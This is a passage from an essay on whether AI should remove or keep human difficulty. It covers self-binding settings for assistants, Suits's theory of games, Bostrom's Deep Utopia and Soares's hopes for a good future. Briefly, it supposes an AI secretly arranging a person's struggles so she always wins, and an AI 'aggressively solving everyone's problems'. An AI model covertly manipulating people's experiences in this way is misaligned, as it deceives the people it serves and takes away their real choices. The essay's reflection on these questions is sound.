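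An override works less well when Nadia wants to bind herself, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Nadia might ask the assistant on a calm Sunday never to write an angry message for her, then demand one on Friday night. One compromise would be to let her choose on Sunday how long the assistant should wait before acting on a change of mind. She could choose an hour's delay for angry messages and none for anything urgent. But she may misjudge what will be urgent, so she should still have some way to end the arrangement.

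Difficulty that a person has chosen, with a reason she can check and a way out, isn't paternalistic in a way that should worry many people. She can also still keep the drudgery out. The main weakness is that the people who choose difficulty may be those who need it least. Someone who already enjoys thinking hard will turn on the coaching mode, but someone who no longer believes she can face a quarrel won't. A company can make the first step small and describe it honestly. If she still says no, the company will have to accept, as friends and doctors do, that some people will miss out on something good for them.

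### Obstacles in a world without problems

So far, Nadia's difficulties have had a practical point, since somebody has to settle the quarrel. If AI could do everything better than people, the only difficulties left might be ones people set themselves. The philosopher Bernard Suits thought a life like that could still be excellent.

In *The Grasshopper*, Suits (2014) defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but accepts rules that forbid this because they make the task harder. A mountain climber would likewise refuse a helicopter ride to the summit (New Statesman, 2019). Suits concludes that games belong at the heart of any utopia, because people who had everything else would still have a reason to play.

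His definition also helps explain why some added friction is so annoying. He says that outside a game, people regard adding needless obstacles as "a decidedly irrational thing to do" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026). A person who pads a prompt with repeated letters isn't playing, because she never accepted the rule. Nadia, however, has to work out what she is angry about, because her friend can't understand her until she does. A good deal of useful difficulty is therefore not a game, and it would be a mistake to defend it as one.

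The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes up Suits's question in his book *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a condition his website calls "post-instrumental", in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. According to Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom separates two problems. If machines do all the jobs, people can still learn languages, get fit and bring up children, and a good culture of leisure may be enough. Bostrom finds it much harder to say what people would live for if machines made those efforts pointless too, for instance by conditioning people's bodies while they sleep.

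Bostrom is fairly optimistic even then. People could have enormous pleasure, a much greater appreciation of beauty, and "artificial purpose", meaning challenges they set themselves or an AI sets for them. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* arranges his suggestions by how strict a person is about what counts as cheating. Someone who objects to pure pleasure can study art, and someone who wants a risk of failure can climb Everest on foot.

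Perfect knowledge might ruin games, however. Astral Codex Ten imagines a computer that can predict from people's genes and training exactly how much each of them will be able to lift in a year, which would leave little suspense in a weightlifting contest. Dangerous sports raise another problem, because a climber who wants a real risk of death needs rescue to be unavailable. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where the usual protections don't apply, and the review asks what should happen when someone falls into a crevasse there and begs for help. This is the same problem as Nadia's angry Friday message, but with a life at stake. It is hard to believe that a kind rescuer should leave the climber to die because of something the climber signed.

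In *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, agrees with an objection he often hears, that a life without problems would be terrible. He thinks AI could easily destroy the value of the future by "aggressively solving everyone's problems" and granting every request. He guesses that a good future would leave people with real decisions, real consequences and the chance to make mistakes, but would end senseless death and the bad luck that ruins someone's life over a moment's carelessness. He hopes for an AI that cares about everything people care about, including having something left to do.

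This is a better ideal than removing every difficulty or preserving them all. But it depends on building an AI that understands human values well enough to know which difficulties to keep. Soares calls this a long-term goal and says nobody should attempt it with the first powerful systems. For now, developers can use the ideal as an aim, but it doesn't give them a method.

One reader of the post suggests that a very advanced AI could act like a game designer, learning how difficult each person wants life to be and adjusting the world so that the right amount of effort leads to a satisfying success. But Nadia's feeling of achievement would then be another proxy, as easy to exploit as reported meaning. For example, she might win every struggle the AI arranged without ever knowing whether she could have lost.

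### Being needed

Another reader distinguishes problems people work on for the solution from problems they work on for the challenge. Cancer researchers may love their work, but any sane person would press a button that ended cancer. The reader suspects that the challenge gets some of its value from the stakes, so simulating the search for a cure might not feel the same once the cure exists. If that is right, chosen obstacles can replace the effort of important work without replacing its stakes.

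If a nurse stays at home, someone may go without care. Many people want to be needed in this way, and choosing a harder hobby such as climbing won't give them that, because nobody is let down if they stay at home. Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which would give the climber someone to climb for. Astral Codex Ten calls this a little gimmicky. The trouble seems to be that the first person created the need in order to have it met, and the two could drop the arrangement without losing anything else.

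Whether this matters depends on what makes a life meaningful. According to Hammerton, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, so a life in which nobody needed one's efforts would lack meaning. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Hammerton finds this at least plausible, but says that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh great pleasure against a loss of meaning. Most people would probably accept some loss of meaning to end disease, but it is less clear that they would accept it for slightly better birthday messages.

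Some needs are for a particular person, which makes them harder for a machine to meet. The Independent reports that Bostrom's defences against futility include caring for someone you love and making a gift by hand. A grandmother who asked her grandchildren to remember her wanted their memories of her, even if a machine's record would be more accurate. Nadia's friend may likewise want an apology from Nadia, and a better one from an assistant wouldn't be a substitute. But Bostrom also suggests that with good enough technology, parents who looked after their own children might be doing them slight harm. If he is right, a loving parent would have a reason to let the technology take over, however much she wanted to be needed.

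Being needed also depends on what other people do, so Nadia can't secure it through her own settings. She could turn on every coaching feature, learn to handle a quarrel without an AI draft, and become someone a friend in distress would want to call. Her friend might still turn to her own assistant instead, because it is available at any hour and needs nothing in return.
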